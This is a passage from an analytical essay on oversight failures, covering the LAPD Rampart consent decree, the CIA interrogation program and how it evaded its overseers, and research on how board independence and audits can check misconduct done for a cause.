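Serious uses of force had fallen every year since 2004. Stops had doubled since 2002 and a larger share led to an arrest, which is evidence against the fear that oversight had made officers passive. Recorded crime was down in every police division. Eighty-three percent of residents rated the department's work good or excellent, though one in ten Black residents said that almost none of the officers they met treated them and their friends and families with respect.

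The results are encouraging, but a before-and-after study cannot show that the decree produced them. William Bratton became chief in 2002 with his own ambitious program, and the researchers credited strong leadership as well as strong oversight. Without a similar city that had neither, nobody can separate their effects from each other or from whatever else was reducing crime.

Using 2002 as the baseline makes the later figures look better. From 1998 internal affairs investigated every complaint against an officer, and complaints rose from 2,712 in 1997 to 7,450 in 2001. The ratio of arrests to crimes fell by 40 percent over roughly the same period. In late 2002 the department let commanders classify complaints as non-disciplinary, and by 2006 the arrest ratio was back at its 1998 level. Part of the growth in enforcement after 2002 was therefore a recovery from the earlier decline, and it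 followed a loosening of one form of oversight. The same rule change, rather than better conduct, may explain why upheld complaints fell from 5,105 in 2002 to 1,899 in 2005.

The study also did not measure the planted evidence and false testimony that were central to Rampart. These do not appear in counts of force, and a resident who is pleased with the police would not know about them. The study may also not have been fully independent. Police Magazine (2009) reported that Bratton had requested it and that a foundation that supports the department had paid for it. NBC Los Angeles' *Study LAPD Capable of Improving* reported that LAPD officials hoped to use it to persuade a judge to end the decree.

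Critics of consent decrees have used the same weak design. *Evaluating Police Consent Decrees* (2026), by PORAC, a California police officers' association, compares crime in the three years before and after decrees in Seattle, New Orleans, Albuquerque and Cleveland, and attributes rises in violent crime to the decrees. Like the Harvard study, it cannot rule out other causes.

### Later failures in Los Angeles, Baltimore and Memphis

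The LAPD's specialized units continued to face misconduct allegations after the decree. In 2020 prosecutors charged six officers of the Metropolitan Division, an elite unit that many Rampart officers had gone on to join, over false records that labeled people as gang members. Several of those prosecutions later failed, but California's attorney general barred police from using the LAPD's entries in the state gang database. In 2023 the department and the FBI investigated a gang unit in the Mission Division whose officers had allegedly switched off body cameras to hide stops and stolen from people they searched.

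The misconduct of Baltimore's Gun Trace Task Force resembled Perez's more than Hewitt's. Its officers robbed people of cash and drugs and claimed overtime they had not worked. Eight were convicted after federal indictments that began in 2017. One testified that their sergeant had told them to carry replica guns to plant if they hurt someone without cause. Superiors had praised the squad for its gun seizures. Investigators from outside the city's police force exposed the squad after coming across one of its officers while pursuing heroin dealers.

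The Memphis police chief set up the SCORPION unit in 2021 to reduce violent crime, and the mayor publicly cited its arrest numbers as a success. In January 2023, five of its officers beat Tyre Nichols, who died three days later. In their first report, police portrayed Nichols as the aggressor, but a camera on a utility pole had recorded the beating. The city disbanded the unit that month.

Scandals are not a fair sample of such units, but these two suggest that good headline numbers are a poor reason to relax supervision. In both cities, as at Rampart, the decisive evidence came from a source the unit could not edit.

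### Warning signs an overseer could have seen

Any of the signs below would have justified an inspection by someone from outside Rampart, though none would have proved misconduct. A busy anti-gang unit will attract some false complaints, and hindsight makes patterns look clearer than they were. The first five signs come from the LAPD board's review of records the department already held.

- **Injuries were high for the amount of force used.** From 1994 to 1998, 59 percent of incidents in which Rampart officers used non-lethal force injured the suspect. The next highest of five comparable districts had 51 percent. Better reporting could explain some of the difference, which is a reason to check the medical records.
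- **The same few names kept recurring.** Managers said that gang members complained about hard-working officers in revenge. But most officers doing the same work drew few complaints, while a handful drew a great many. Two CRASH officers with repeated upheld complaints still worked as partners.
- **People withdrew complaints that the evidence supported.** Some complainants said they had been beaten, then said a few days later that they had only fallen. Investigators dismissed every one of these cases, although the injuries did not fit a simple fall.
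- **Strangers told the same story.** Two people with no apparent connection each said that an officer had driven wildly and braked so that their head hit the partition in the police car.
- **Records that should have existed did not.** CRASH reports cited citizen informants, but an audit in the late 1990s found no informant files in the unit. The detective managers responsible for CRASH received no performance evaluations after 1995.
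- **The department put off buying the tool that would have joined these records up.** An editorial, Los Angeles Times' *LAPD's Unlearned Lessons*, noted that the mayor had left unused more than $163,000 in federal money for a computer system to identify problem officers.

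## When every approval is given: the CIA interrogation program

Unlike the Rampart officers, who hid their conduct from supervisors, the people who ran the CIA's secret interrogation program after September 2001 told their overseers a good deal about it and obtained written approval for harsh methods. These included slamming prisoners against a wall, keeping them awake for days, and waterboarding, in which an interrogator pours water over a cloth on a prisoner's face to create the sensation of drowning. By the end of 2002, Justice Department lawyers, White House officials, congressional leaders, the CIA's inspector general and its medical staff all knew something about the program. The CIA kept using the methods until November 2007.

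### The case for the program, and its scale

Officials feared another mass attack and believed that harsh methods would get the information needed to prevent it. Their fear was reasonable, since letters containing anthrax reached news organizations and two senators soon after the September 11 attacks, and the public expected worse. *Minority Views* (Chambliss, Burr, et al., 2014), a dissent by Republican senators, describes a CIA workforce traumatized by the deaths and determined to prevent more.

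The belief that harsh methods worked had much weaker support. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014), the main public account, quotes a 1989 letter in which the CIA told Congress that inhumane techniques "will probably result in false answers". The CIA did not review its earlier experience with such techniques before starting the program. It relied on two contract psychologists from an Air Force school that teaches personnel to resist interrogation, neither of whom had worked as an interrogator. They turned the school's training exercises into a list of "enhanced interrogation techniques".

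CIA lawyers were working on a legal defense in November 2001, four months before the agency held its first prisoner. Their draft suggested that necessity might excuse officials "who tortured to obtain information that saved many lives". This is the same reasoning the believer uses, that saving enough lives justifies breaking any rule.

According to the Committee, the CIA held at least 119 people and used the techniques on at least 39 of them. At least 26 of those held did not meet the agency's own legal standard for detention. One prisoner died in November 2002, apparently of hypothermia, after staff left him partly naked and chained to a concrete floor. Interrogators waterboarded Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the September 11 attacks, at least 183 times. The program cost more than $300 million, not counting staff, and the psychologists' company received $81 million.

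### Justice Department lawyers

The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law permits, approved ten techniques on August 1, 2002, for use on Abu Zubaydah, the CIA's first prisoner. CIA officials had told the lawyers that the interrogation team was certain he was withholding information about planned attacks. They also said that any repetition "will not be substantial", and that experience at the military school suggested no lasting mental harm.

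Interrogators soon departed from that description. The CIA Inspector General's *Counterterrorism Detention and Interrogation Activities* (2004) counted 83 applications of the waterboard in tapes and records of the early interrogations. Most applications lasted less than ten seconds. The legal opinion described a small, controlled flow of water, but interrogators poured large volumes continuously. One of them explained that the CIA's version was different because it was "for real".

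The lawyers could have asked to read the cables from the site or to question the CIA's doctors. The Committee found that the lawyers verified nothing independently. They warned that their conclusions might not apply if the facts changed, but they relied on the CIA to report any change, and it rarely did.

Accurate information might not have changed the outcome. According to the CIA's general counsel, when the Attorney General learned that interrogators had waterboarded one man 119 times, he replied that this was well within the legal opinion. In later opinions, from 2005 and 2007, the Office of Legal Counsel held that the techniques were lawful partly because they produced intelligence that was otherwise unavailable. Its evidence for this was a set of examples from the CIA.

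### The White House

White House officials could have ended the program but repeatedly chose to continue it. In mid-2003 the White House said publicly that the United States treated prisoners humanely, and the CIA asked whether the program still had political support. In its briefing slides, the CIA warned that ending the program would "result in loss of life, possibly extensive". The officials at the briefing reaffirmed the program.

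The White House had directed the CIA not to brief Secretary of State Colin Powell or the secretary of defense on the program's details, and the two learned them only that September. A CIA lawyer's email from July recorded the White House's concern that Powell would "blow his stack".

Sources disagree about what President Bush knew. CIA records show no briefing of the president on the specific techniques before April 2006, by which time interrogators had already used them on 38 of the 39 prisoners. Bush wrote in his autobiography that he had approved them in 2002, but a former CIA lawyer's memoir disputes this. KPBS's *CIA Bruised By Probes Of Prisoner Abuse* (2009) reports that senior CIA officials in Washington helped devise the program's rules and closely monitored the results, so it was not the work of a rogue unit.

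### Congress

The CIA first told the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee about the techniques in September 2002, after interrogators had used them. When the committee's chair, Bob Graham, asked for more information that year, CIA officials noted to each other that he would leave the committee in January, and did not respond. The CIA did not tell the committee's other members until September 6, 2006, the day President Bush publicly acknowledged the program. By then, 117 of the 119 prisoners had entered CIA custody.

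The CIA's general counsel told the inspector general that nobody at the early briefings had expressed concern. No detailed records of those briefings exist, so this claim is hard to confirm. Chambliss and colleagues reject the conclusion that the CIA impeded Congress, and point out that Michael Hayden, who became CIA director in 2006, briefed every member of the oversight committees.

Two or three legislators sworn to secrecy could do little, since passing a law or cutting a budget takes a majority. Once its members knew more, Congress voted to restrict the CIA to the methods in the Army's published interrogation manual. The bill had passed both houses by February 2008, but Bush vetoed it.

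### The inspector general and the medical staff

The CIA's inspector general could investigate the program and recommend changes, but could not order anyone to stop. The office learned of the program only after a detainee's death in November 2002, when the CIA had already held at least 22 people. Senior officials later overruled its recommendations to hold people accountable in two cases, including that death. In 2005 the CIA's director asked the inspector general not to start new reviews until existing ones were finished. In 2007 a later director, Michael Hayden, ordered a review of the inspector general's own office.

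Outside overseers also had to contend with the agency's control of its records. A letter from the CIA Inspector General (2004) shows that the Intelligence Oversight Board, a White House body, had asked for documents underlying the 2004 review. The inspector general told the board to ask the CIA's lawyers for the documents they had written.

Nobody had consulted the medical staff, who were closest to the prisoners, about the risks before the Justice Department approved the techniques. The staff later argued that the military school's experience of waterboarding was almost irrelevant, because the CIA used it so differently. In a memo, the CIA medical office (CIA, 2004) also objected that the contract psychologists were evaluating their own work, because the same people applied a technique, judged its effectiveness and implicitly proposed using it again. The psychologists were reportedly paid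 $1,800 a day, four times as much as interrogators who could not use the technique.

From January 2003 the CIA's guidelines required medical monitoring whenever interrogators used an enhanced technique, so a collective refusal by the medical staff might have halted the program. The staff stayed, and on at least one occasion treated a prisoner's swelling so that interrogators could keep him standing and awake. Some may have thought that prisoners would be worse off without them, but their presence also met the monitoring requirement and so allowed the techniques to continue.

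### The tapes

Video recordings could have shown overseers what the interrogators were doing. The CIA made 92 tapes of two prisoners, Abu Zubaydah and Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri. A CIA lawyer who watched them in late 2002 reported that interrogators had followed the Justice Department's guidance. The CIA Inspector General reviewed the tapes in May 2003 and found that 11 were blank, two were almost blank and two were broken. The tapes also had a 21-hour gap that included two waterboarding sessions.

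The CIA destroyed the tapes in 2005, after a proposal for an independent commission renewed calls inside the agency to get rid of them. Senator Udall (2014), in *SSCI Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program*, said that White House officials had objected to the destruction. Hayden later assured the Senate committee that the written cables were a more than adequate substitute. But the cables omitted that Abu Zubaydah had become completely unresponsive during waterboarding, which the committee learned from internal emails.

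The destruction led senators to ask for the cables instead. Their staff summarized what they read, and in March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 for a full study.

### What worked, in part

Some CIA officers objected in writing. In late 2002 interrogators judged that al-Nashiri was cooperating, and they opposed further harsh treatment. Headquarters disagreed and sent an untrained officer, who threatened him with an unloaded handgun and a power drill. Newly arrived officers heard about this and reported it in January 2003, which led the inspector general to investigate. The Justice Department declined to prosecute. When a contractor recommended using the techniques on al-Nashiri again, the chief interrogator threatened to quit and called the program a train wreck waiting to happen. These objections did not stop the program, but they left a record that outsiders could use years later.

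The FBI, whose agents had been the first to question Abu Zubaydah, objected early and limited its involvement. ABC News' *CIA Used Power Drills, Guns, Threats Against Children* reports that those agents and the bureau's director, Robert Mueller, were the strongest internal objectors. The FBI's withdrawal could not stop the program, which had other staff available, and it removed experienced interrogators and potential witnesses from the interrogations. The CIA later refused Mueller's requests for access to prisoners.

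The inspector general's 2004 review achieved more. It recommended that the CIA seek an updated legal opinion, and the agency suspended the techniques in mid-2004. The suspension was temporary. The Justice Department approved the techniques for individual prisoners and then issued new general opinions in May 2005.

Exposure and outsiders' refusal to cooperate did the most to end the program. Press reports and pressure from host governments forced the CIA to move prisoners out of almost every country where it held them. One site closed partly because the host country would not admit a seriously ill prisoner to a local hospital. A 2005 law on the treatment of detainees and a 2006 Supreme Court ruling caused another suspension. The CIA had detained at least 113 people by the end of 2004, and only six more after that. The inspector general's review may have contributed to this decline, but host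 governments and hospitals could refuse to cooperate without needing anyone in Washington to agree.

### Did the program prevent attacks?

The CIA had justified the techniques by citing plots stopped and terrorists captured. The Committee examined 20 of the most prominent examples and found all of them wrong in fundamental respects. In some, it found no connection between the success and anything a prisoner said during or after the techniques' use. In the rest, the CIA either already had the information from another source or had obtained it from the prisoner before using the techniques.

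In its formal response, the CIA (2013) maintained that the program had produced unique intelligence that helped disrupt plots and save lives. It accepted that some of its claims had been inaccurate but denied a pattern of deliberate deception. It also conceded that it had never carried out a comprehensive, independent analysis of the techniques and that letting the contractors assess their own methods had been a conflict of interest.

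Chambliss and colleagues reviewed 17 of the 20 cases and disputed many of the Committee's findings. Three cases show where they disagree.

| Case | The Committee | The minority senators |
|---|---|---|
| Jose Padilla, linked to a "dirty bomb" plot | Abu Zubaydah identified Padilla to FBI agents in April 2002, over three months before the approved techniques began | By then the CIA had kept Abu Zubaydah awake for 126.5 of 136 hours |
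| Capture of Ramzi bin al-Shibh, September 2002 | Abu Zubaydah had given the FBI similar information earlier, and nothing on where to find bin al-Shibh | What he said in August 2002 helped lead to the raids |
| Capture of Hambali, a Southeast Asian militant | Nothing Mohammed said during or after the techniques played a role | Information from Mohammed and another prisoner started the search that found Hambali |

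The Padilla dispute is partly about what counts as enhanced interrogation. The Committee counts from August 2002, when the Justice Department approved the techniques, whereas the minority includes the sleep deprivation used earlier, in April. But if that sleep deprivation was an enhanced technique, the CIA was using it before the lawyers had approved any.

The minority also objects that the Committee discounted information that only confirmed what the CIA already knew, although confirmation can be valuable. This is a fair point about usefulness, but it does not support the CIA's claim to the Justice Department that the information was otherwise unavailable.

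The Committee had noted that seven of the 39 prisoners subjected to the techniques produced no intelligence reports. The minority replied that the other 82 percent did, compared with 57.5 percent of prisoners who were not subjected to them. But the CIA presumably chose prisoners it thought knew more, which could explain the difference.

The minority's strongest complaint about process is that the Committee interviewed no CIA staff. A criminal investigation made interviews difficult until August 2012, and the Committee used records of earlier interviews instead. The lack of interviews weakens its conclusions about motive, such as whether officials meant to mislead, more than its conclusions about when a piece of information first reached the files.

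MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014) quotes a rebuttal calling the program an essential part of the groundwork for the 2011 operation that killed Osama bin Laden. According to the rebuttal, Mohammed and another prisoner's lies about bin Laden's courier were revealing because others had already linked the courier to them. However, the Committee reports that a prisoner named Hassan Ghul gave information on a key bin Laden associate before the CIA used the techniques on him.

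Overall, the Committee has the better case on the most important question, whether the techniques were necessary. Some prisoners gave useful information after harsh treatment, and in a few cases the treatment may have helped. But the legal approval depended on the techniques being necessary. By 2013 the CIA took no position on whether other means would have worked, and said the answer would "forever remain unknowable". If that is right, nobody could have known the techniques were necessary when the Justice Department relied on that claim.

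### Why a prevented catastrophe is hard to check

The absence of an attack is weak evidence that a program prevented one, unless an attack was likely without it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a major attack in any year was 5 percent without the program. Five years without an attack would then be only about 1.3 times as likely if the program was perfect as if it was useless. If the yearly chance was 50 percent, they would be 32 times as likely. The CIA ran the program and was also a main source of information about how serious the threat was.

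Evaluators could instead look at individual successes, but the CIA controlled the evidence for those too. Two senior officers who assessed the program in 2004 relied on briefings from the people running it, and called it a success without addressing the techniques. They thought a real test of the techniques would violate the rules on human experimentation. In 2005 the CIA asked two outsiders to review the program. One lacked relevant expertise, depended heavily on the program's staff for facts, and declared the program a great success. The other concluded there was no objective way to tell whether the techniques worked. The CIA Inspector General had also concluded that their effectiveness "cannot be so easily measured".

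A reviewer with access to the files could have run a simpler test by checking, for each claimed success, when the information first arrived, who supplied it, and what interrogators had done to that person by then. According to the Committee, none of the CIA's reviews did this. The test could have exposed false claims while the program was still running, though it would not have settled whether other methods would have worked.

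### What changed afterwards

In January 2009 President Obama barred the CIA from running detention facilities and from using any interrogation method not in the Army manual. Dianne Feinstein, chair of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, warned in 2014 that a later president could reverse that order alone. Congress put the restriction on methods into law in the defense authorization act for 2016. The CIA also adopted eight internal recommendations and reported that it now carried out structured annual reviews of some sensitive activities.

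Accountability changed less. The Justice Department closed its criminal investigation in 2012. In 2014, Udall told the Senate that nobody had been held to account and that some of those involved still held senior CIA positions.

The agency also kept considerable control over the evidence. Senate staff had to work in a building the CIA leased, using documents that CIA contractors had screened first. In 2010 the CIA removed nearly 1,000 documents from the staff's database. The White House withheld about 9,400 more. In 2014 CIA employees improperly searched the committee's computers for an internal CIA review that, according to Udall, had confirmed many of the committee's findings. The CIA described the review as incomplete drafts and refused to hand over all of it.

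### What an overseer should look for

Secrecy and urgency are sometimes justified, so neither proves misconduct. The features below give an overseer of such a program reason to insist on seeing the evidence directly.

- The approval depends on facts that only the applicants can supply. An overseer should obtain at least some of those facts from someone who does not need the approval, whether the subject is a prison or an AI model that outside evaluators are testing.
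- Any result counts as a reason to continue. If a prisoner talked, the techniques had worked, and if not, he must have been withholding something. Some CIA participants told the inspector general that such judgments rested too heavily on what a prisoner ought to know. Before giving approval, an overseer should ask what result would end the program.
- People with a legitimate interest have not been told. CIA officers instructed some US ambassadors not to discuss the program with their own department. It is worth asking who has been left out, and whether the reason is security or the objection they would raise.
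- Nobody can produce a basic count. In 2009 a CIA officer told Hayden that there had been more prisoners than the 98 the agency had reported. According to the officer's email, Hayden's instruction was to choose whatever date kept the number at 98.
- Written records become thinner. The CIA's interrogation records grew less detailed over the years, and supervisors sometimes told staff not to put their concerns in writing.
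- There is no plan for stopping. CIA officers decided early on that Abu Zubaydah should remain cut off from the world for the rest of his life, and the agency never had a workable plan for what to do with its prisoners. An approval that expires on a fixed date would at least make the program's supporters argue for it again, preferably before someone who has not approved it already.

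## Choosing a board that can refuse

Unlike the CIA's inspector general and medical staff, a board of directors can order an organization to stop and can dismiss a chief executive who refuses. It is less certain whether directors would use that power against misconduct that serves their own cause.

The usual argument for independent directors is that they check managers who serve themselves at shareholders' expense, so it does not address misconduct meant to serve the organization. Nili (2023), in the Columbia Business Law Review, argues that directors increasingly have to prevent misconduct even when it is compatible with shareholder value. Mission-driven organizations have a similar problem, because a director with no financial interest in a breach may still want it to succeed.

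Directors who can refuse need information from people other than the one asking for approval. *An Empirical Analysis of the Relation Between Corporate Governance and Management Fraud* (Beasley, 1994) cites critics who say that chief executives can dominate a board by influencing who joins it, setting its agenda and controlling what it learns. Directors also need someone ready to take over, so that they can refuse even if the chief executive threatens to resign. At Rampart, a captain backed down when the supervisor running CRASH threatened to quit. Directors need time to read the papers and question staff, which a volunteer with several other board seats may not have. They must also be able to object without losing a job, a grant or most of their friends.

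### Formal and social independence

A director is formally independent if they have no job, contract or family tie with the people they oversee. Social independence also rules out being friends with those people, sharing a social circle with them, or owing them for career help, such as being given a position by the chief executive.

Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It Pays to Have Friends*, compared directors' formal and social independence from the chief executive at Fortune 100 companies from 1996 to 2005. They treated a shared university, home region, military service, academic discipline or industry as a sign of a social tie. Formally independent directors held a majority on 87 percent of boards, but those who also had no social ties to the chief executive held a majority on 62 percent. In 2000, ten of the 13 directors at the health-care company Cardinal Health were formally independent, and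 only five of those ten were also socially independent. One of the other five came from the chief executive's hometown, had attended the same university and had given the chief executive's son a job.

Formal independence alone made no significant difference to the chief executive's pay. Where the board's majority was also socially independent, pay was $3.3 million lower on average, in a sample whose mean was $12.8 million. The evidence is correlational, and a powerful chief executive may be able both to fill a board with friends and to demand higher pay. The study measured pay and dismissals, not misconduct, and it inferred friendships from biographies.

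### Boards and company fraud

Beasley compared 75 US companies accused of management fraud with 75 others of similar size, in the same industry and on the same stock exchange. The board data come from the year before each fraud.

| | Fraud companies | No-fraud companies |
|---|---|---|
| Directors who were not current employees | 50% | 65% |
| Average service of those outside directors | 3.8 years | 6.6 years |
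| Company shares those directors held | 5.4% | 12.0% |
| Audit committee that met during the year | 27% | 56% |
| Chair was also chief executive or president | 85% | 73% |

All of these differences except the last remained significant after Beasley adjusted for growth, financial trouble and other company characteristics. Outside directors had served longer at the honest companies, which is a reason for caution about very short limits on directors' terms. The existence of an audit committee proves little, because 41 percent of the fraud companies had one but many of these committees never met.

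This evidence is also correlational. The fraud companies were growing faster and had more often been in financial trouble, so their managers may have been under extra pressure that the adjustments missed. Beasley adds that good managers may choose outside directors to advertise their honesty, in which case the outside directors did not prevent fraud.

Later research broadly agrees with Beasley. Neville, Byron and colleagues combined 135 studies and found that board independence is generally associated with less misconduct, though the link is weaker in more corrupt countries. According to Lehigh College of Business, where two of the researchers work, the benefit shrinks considerably where people accept corruption as a normal part of business. By analogy, a formally independent director may be of little use if everyone they know would admire the misconduct.

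Khanna, Kim and Lu (2015), in *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud*, studied 2,736 US companies from 1996 to 2006, including 309 fraud cases that named the chief executive. For each company, they measured the share of directors, and of the four most senior executives below the chief executive, who had taken up their posts during that chief executive's tenure. Long (2015), in *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud (Digest Summary)*, reports that companies where all the directors had arrived under the current chief executive were 19 percent more likely to commit fraud than companies where none had, and the fraud was 14 percent less likely to come to light. The corresponding figures for the four executives were 20 and 12 percent.

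A simple count of detected frauds would have hidden most of this, because 19 percent more fraud and 14 percent less detection raise the count by only about 2 percent (1.19 × 0.86 = 1.02). But Khanna and colleagues needed a statistical model to separate fraud from detection, so the split depends on the model's assumptions. They accounted for how long the chief executive had served, but could not rule out that dishonest chief executives pick compliant colleagues, which would make the appointments part of the fraud rather than a cause of it.

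The same study found that shared schools, employers and clubs had no significant effect on fraud, which complicates the case for social independence. Khanna and colleagues suggest that such ties create less loyalty than an appointment does. Other results are mixed. Chidambaran, Kedia and Prabhala (2010) found that the link between fraud and a director's ties to the chief executive depended on the kind of institution where the tie began. Luong (2024), in *CEO Connectedness and Firm Transparency*, found that companies with better-connected chief executives were less transparent.

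Career debt should therefore count most when judging a candidate, and a shared university much less. But in a small field that depends on a few funders, two people may share friends, past employers and hopes for the next grant, which is a much closer tie than having attended the same large university.

Making a board more independent can also lead the chief executive to form closer ties with other top executives. Kim and Lu (2016), in *Are Executive Suite Independence and Board Independence Interrelated?*, found that when a change in regulation forced some companies to have more independent boards, their chief executives became more closely connected to their top executives through new appointments and existing social ties. This natural experiment is stronger evidence than the comparisons above, though it concerns connections, not misconduct. A board should therefore have a say in hiring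 and dismissing the heads of finance and legal affairs, who are often the first to see a problem.

### What the charity data show

*Why Bad Things Happen to Good Organizations* (Harris, Petrovits and Yetman, 2015) provides the closest evidence on nonprofits. Since 2008, US charities have had to tell the tax authority whether they discovered a significant diversion of assets, meaning theft or unauthorized use. The study matched 764 reports of a diversion with 764 charities that reported none, by year, field and size.

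The share of independent directors made no significant difference once the model included other governance measures. It averaged 81 percent at charities with a diversion and 84 percent at the others. At least half the charities in each group formally had fully independent boards, so the measure had little power to distinguish the groups. The measure is also weak because the tax definition of independence lets a director earn up to $10,000 a year from the charity as a contractor and doesn't cover friendships or career favors.

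Board practices were more informative. Diversions were less common where the board received the annual tax return before filing, where the charity had a conflict-of-interest policy and where an outside accountant audited the books. They were also less common at charities that owed money to bondholders or received government grants. Harris and colleagues reported a 38 percent reduction for each of these last two factors, but converting their logistic coefficients in the usual way gives about 32 percent lower odds.

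The result for government grants is fragile. Charities with a diversion were more likely to receive such grants than those without one (46 percent versus 33 percent). The relationship reverses only after the model adjusts for the number of revenue sources, a count that includes government grants. The result for bondholders does not have this problem, but it may arise because lenders prefer well-run charities.

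These findings are correlational and cover only diversions that a charity discovered and disclosed. Well-governed charities may detect more of their diversions, which would hide part of the benefit of good governance. A charity can also report a policy that nobody follows. Most importantly, the cases are largely theft, which is easier to find in the accounts than a misleading statement to a regulator.

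Boards need these routines even when their members mean well. *Searching for Optimal Governance on the Nonprofit Board* quotes the head of a network of Jewish charitable funders on a series of nonprofit scandals. He said nobody on the boards had ill will, but "they simply didn't have the mechanisms in place".

### Outside ties as a check

Careers, friends and funders outside the cause can help staff, as well as directors, resist misconduct. Suppose two researchers notice the same false statement in a report. One has only ever worked in the field, rents a room from a colleague and hopes for a grant from the organization's main funder. The other could go back to working at their former hospital, and most of their friends have never heard of the organization. Even if both believe in the cause equally, the second risks far less by objecting.

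Nobody seems to have directly tested whether people like the second researcher object more often, so the support is indirect. Charities with bondholders, who can withhold money and need not share the charity's beliefs, tend to have fewer diversions. In the CIA program, host governments and hospitals could refuse to cooperate because they did not depend on the agency's approval.

After adjusting for other factors, Beasley found that outside directors with more seats on other boards were more common at the fraud companies. He had expected them to be better monitors because they had a wider reputation to protect. They may have had too little time, or small companies may have struggled to attract good directors.

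Directors' outside ties can also create a new dependence. *Affiliated Corporate Donations and Director Independence* examined companies that gave to charities connected with their independent directors. Chief executives received more excess pay when the donations went to charities linked to members of the compensation committee. A nonprofit director whose employer depends on grants from the foundation that funds the nonprofit is in a similar position, even if the director is independent under the formal rules.

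Another drawback is that people who have little to lose by leaving may do so without telling anyone why. When the FBI withdrew from the CIA's interrogations, the program continued with fewer potential witnesses. An independent director should therefore speak to people who resign. An organization can also make objecting less risky by hiring some staff from other fields, paying enough for people to save, and discouraging managers from housing or lending money to those they supervise.

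### A seven-member board

Consider an invented nonprofit with five formally independent directors out of seven.

| Director | Formally independent? | Socially independent? | Relevant tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | No | No | Runs the organization |
| Cofounder and research director | No | No | Reports to the chief executive |
| Program officer at the main funder | Yes | No | Staked their reputation on the grant |
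| Researcher at another nonprofit | Yes | No | Chief executive's former housemate |
| Policy analyst | Yes | No | Owes their first job to the chief executive |
| Retired hospital administrator | Yes | Yes | None; answered an advertisement |
| Accountant at a shipping company | Yes | Yes | None; came through a search firm |

The chief executive wants to leave a failed safety test out of a report to a regulator, and argues that disclosure would end a project that could save many lives. Assume both insiders vote for the plan, both socially independent directors vote against it, and each of the other three directors has a 20 percent chance of opposing it. Under simple majority voting, at least two of those three must also vote against the plan to defeat it.

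The table shows the chance of stopping the plan under several arrangements. The first column of percentages assumes the three decide separately, and the second assumes they all vote the same way.

| Arrangement | Deciding separately | Voting as a bloc |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the board as it is | 10% | 20% |
| Replace one of the three with a socially independent director | 36% | 20% |
| Take the cofounder off the board | 49% | 20% |
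| Require five votes out of seven | 49% | 20% |
| Replace two of the three | 100% | 100% |
| Require six votes out of seven | 100% | 100% |

People who share friends and a funder will probably talk before a vote, so the second column may be closer to the truth. In that case, reforms that depend on one member of the circle dissenting achieve nothing. The reliable options are a socially independent majority or a rule that lets two directors block a decision. The blocking rule requires no new directors, but two stubborn directors could use it to stop the organization from acting. It should therefore cover only a short list of decisions, such as withholding information from a regulator, suspending a published safety commitment or dismissing the auditor.

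The 100 percent figures are too optimistic, because the chief executive might persuade an independent director or never bring the plan to the board.

### Recruiting the directors and equipping them

Most boards should aim for enough socially independent directors to defeat a proposal without help from anyone in the chief executive's circle. On a seven-member board, that means four, or two with the blocking rule. Replacing directors is better than adding them. Beasley found more fraud at companies with larger boards, though this too is only a correlation.

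At least one or two directors should doubt some of the beliefs that make the cause feel urgent. They are more useful if they accept the organization's legal purpose but question the claimed stakes and ask why a project can't wait a month. A director who thinks the whole organization is pointless will have little influence and may block good work. No study reviewed here tested the case for such skeptics, which rests on reasoning about how people use a mission to justify misconduct.

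Chief executives should not choose the directors who judge them. Accounting Today's *Study* (2004) reports that 133 companies accused of fraud had less independent nominating committees than 133 similar companies. Hwang and Kim found that the number of directors with social ties to the chief executive grew with the chief executive's tenure, so an independent board may not stay independent. A committee of directors without such ties can run the search for new members and advertise outside the field. The chief executive can comment on candidates' competence but should have no veto. An outside body could also fill one or two seats. Anthropic has tried a different form of this, with a trust that elects some of its directors.

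The board also needs its own lawyer and a budget that the chief executive cannot cut. An organization's usual lawyer takes instructions from management every day, and the CIA's lawyers were drafting a defense of torture before the agency held a prisoner. Any two directors should be able to consult the board's lawyer, request documents and interview staff without asking permission. In the seven-member example, the two outsiders could then obtain a written opinion that omitting the test was illegal, which might change the program officer's vote. The evidence for this arrangement comes from case inquiries, not from comparisons of boards with and without their own lawyers.

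### Do outsiders know enough?

Outsiders may misunderstand technical work, and an organization that has to persuade them may become slow or lose its purpose. Kim and Lu's findings give this objection some support. In companies that were hard for outsiders to learn about, closer ties between the chief executive and other top executives were associated with better operating performance. Trust among insiders can therefore be valuable when outsiders struggle to judge the work.

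But directors need less expertise to refuse misconduct than to run a research program. The hospital administrator in the example may be unable to design a safety test, but can ask whether the law requires a result to be reported and whether the report includes it. Judging whether a test was valid is harder, and for that the board can hire a specialist from outside the circle or recruit one as a director. Both are hard in a field where most experts know one another, so a board may have to accept an expert with some ties and give the deciding votes to others.

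Limiting the outsiders' veto to conduct also protects the mission, because the outsiders can stop a false report without deciding which research to fund. A board with real power can still make a bad decision, as critics said OpenAI's board did when it dismissed its chief executive in 2023. Directors should therefore record their reasons and the evidence they relied on.

### How a captured board looks from outside

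Captured boards usually vote unanimously, but so do many healthy ones, because directors often settle disagreements before a vote. A better sign of independence is that the board has rejected, delayed or substantially changed a proposal from the chief executive. If nobody can remember it doing so in several years, either the proposals were all good enough to approve unchanged or the directors were not testing them.

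How a board gets its information is a clearer sign of whether it has been captured. On a captured board, the chief executive writes or approves every paper, attends every discussion and tells the directors what staff think. A donor can ask whether the directors ever meet without the chief executive, and when one of them last spoke alone with the head of finance.

US charities disclose on their public tax returns how many directors count as independent, whether key people have family or business ties, and whether the board received the return before filing. The returns do not show whether directors owe career advancement to the chief executive, or whether their employers share funders with the charity. An outsider can look for these ties by comparing the directors' employment histories with the chief executive's and checking who funds the directors' current employers.

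## Arranging an outside audit

Directors can refuse a plan only if they know about it, and a chief executive who wants to hide a failed safety test may never mention it. An outside audit gives directors another way to find out.

Whoever arranges an audit has to set the standard, choose the auditor, and decide who pays, what the auditor can access, who sees the findings and what consequences follow. Three field studies that used random assignment, in Indonesia, India and Brazil, show how much these choices matter, but they concern theft and pollution rather than misconduct for a cause.

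### Auditors compared with community meetings

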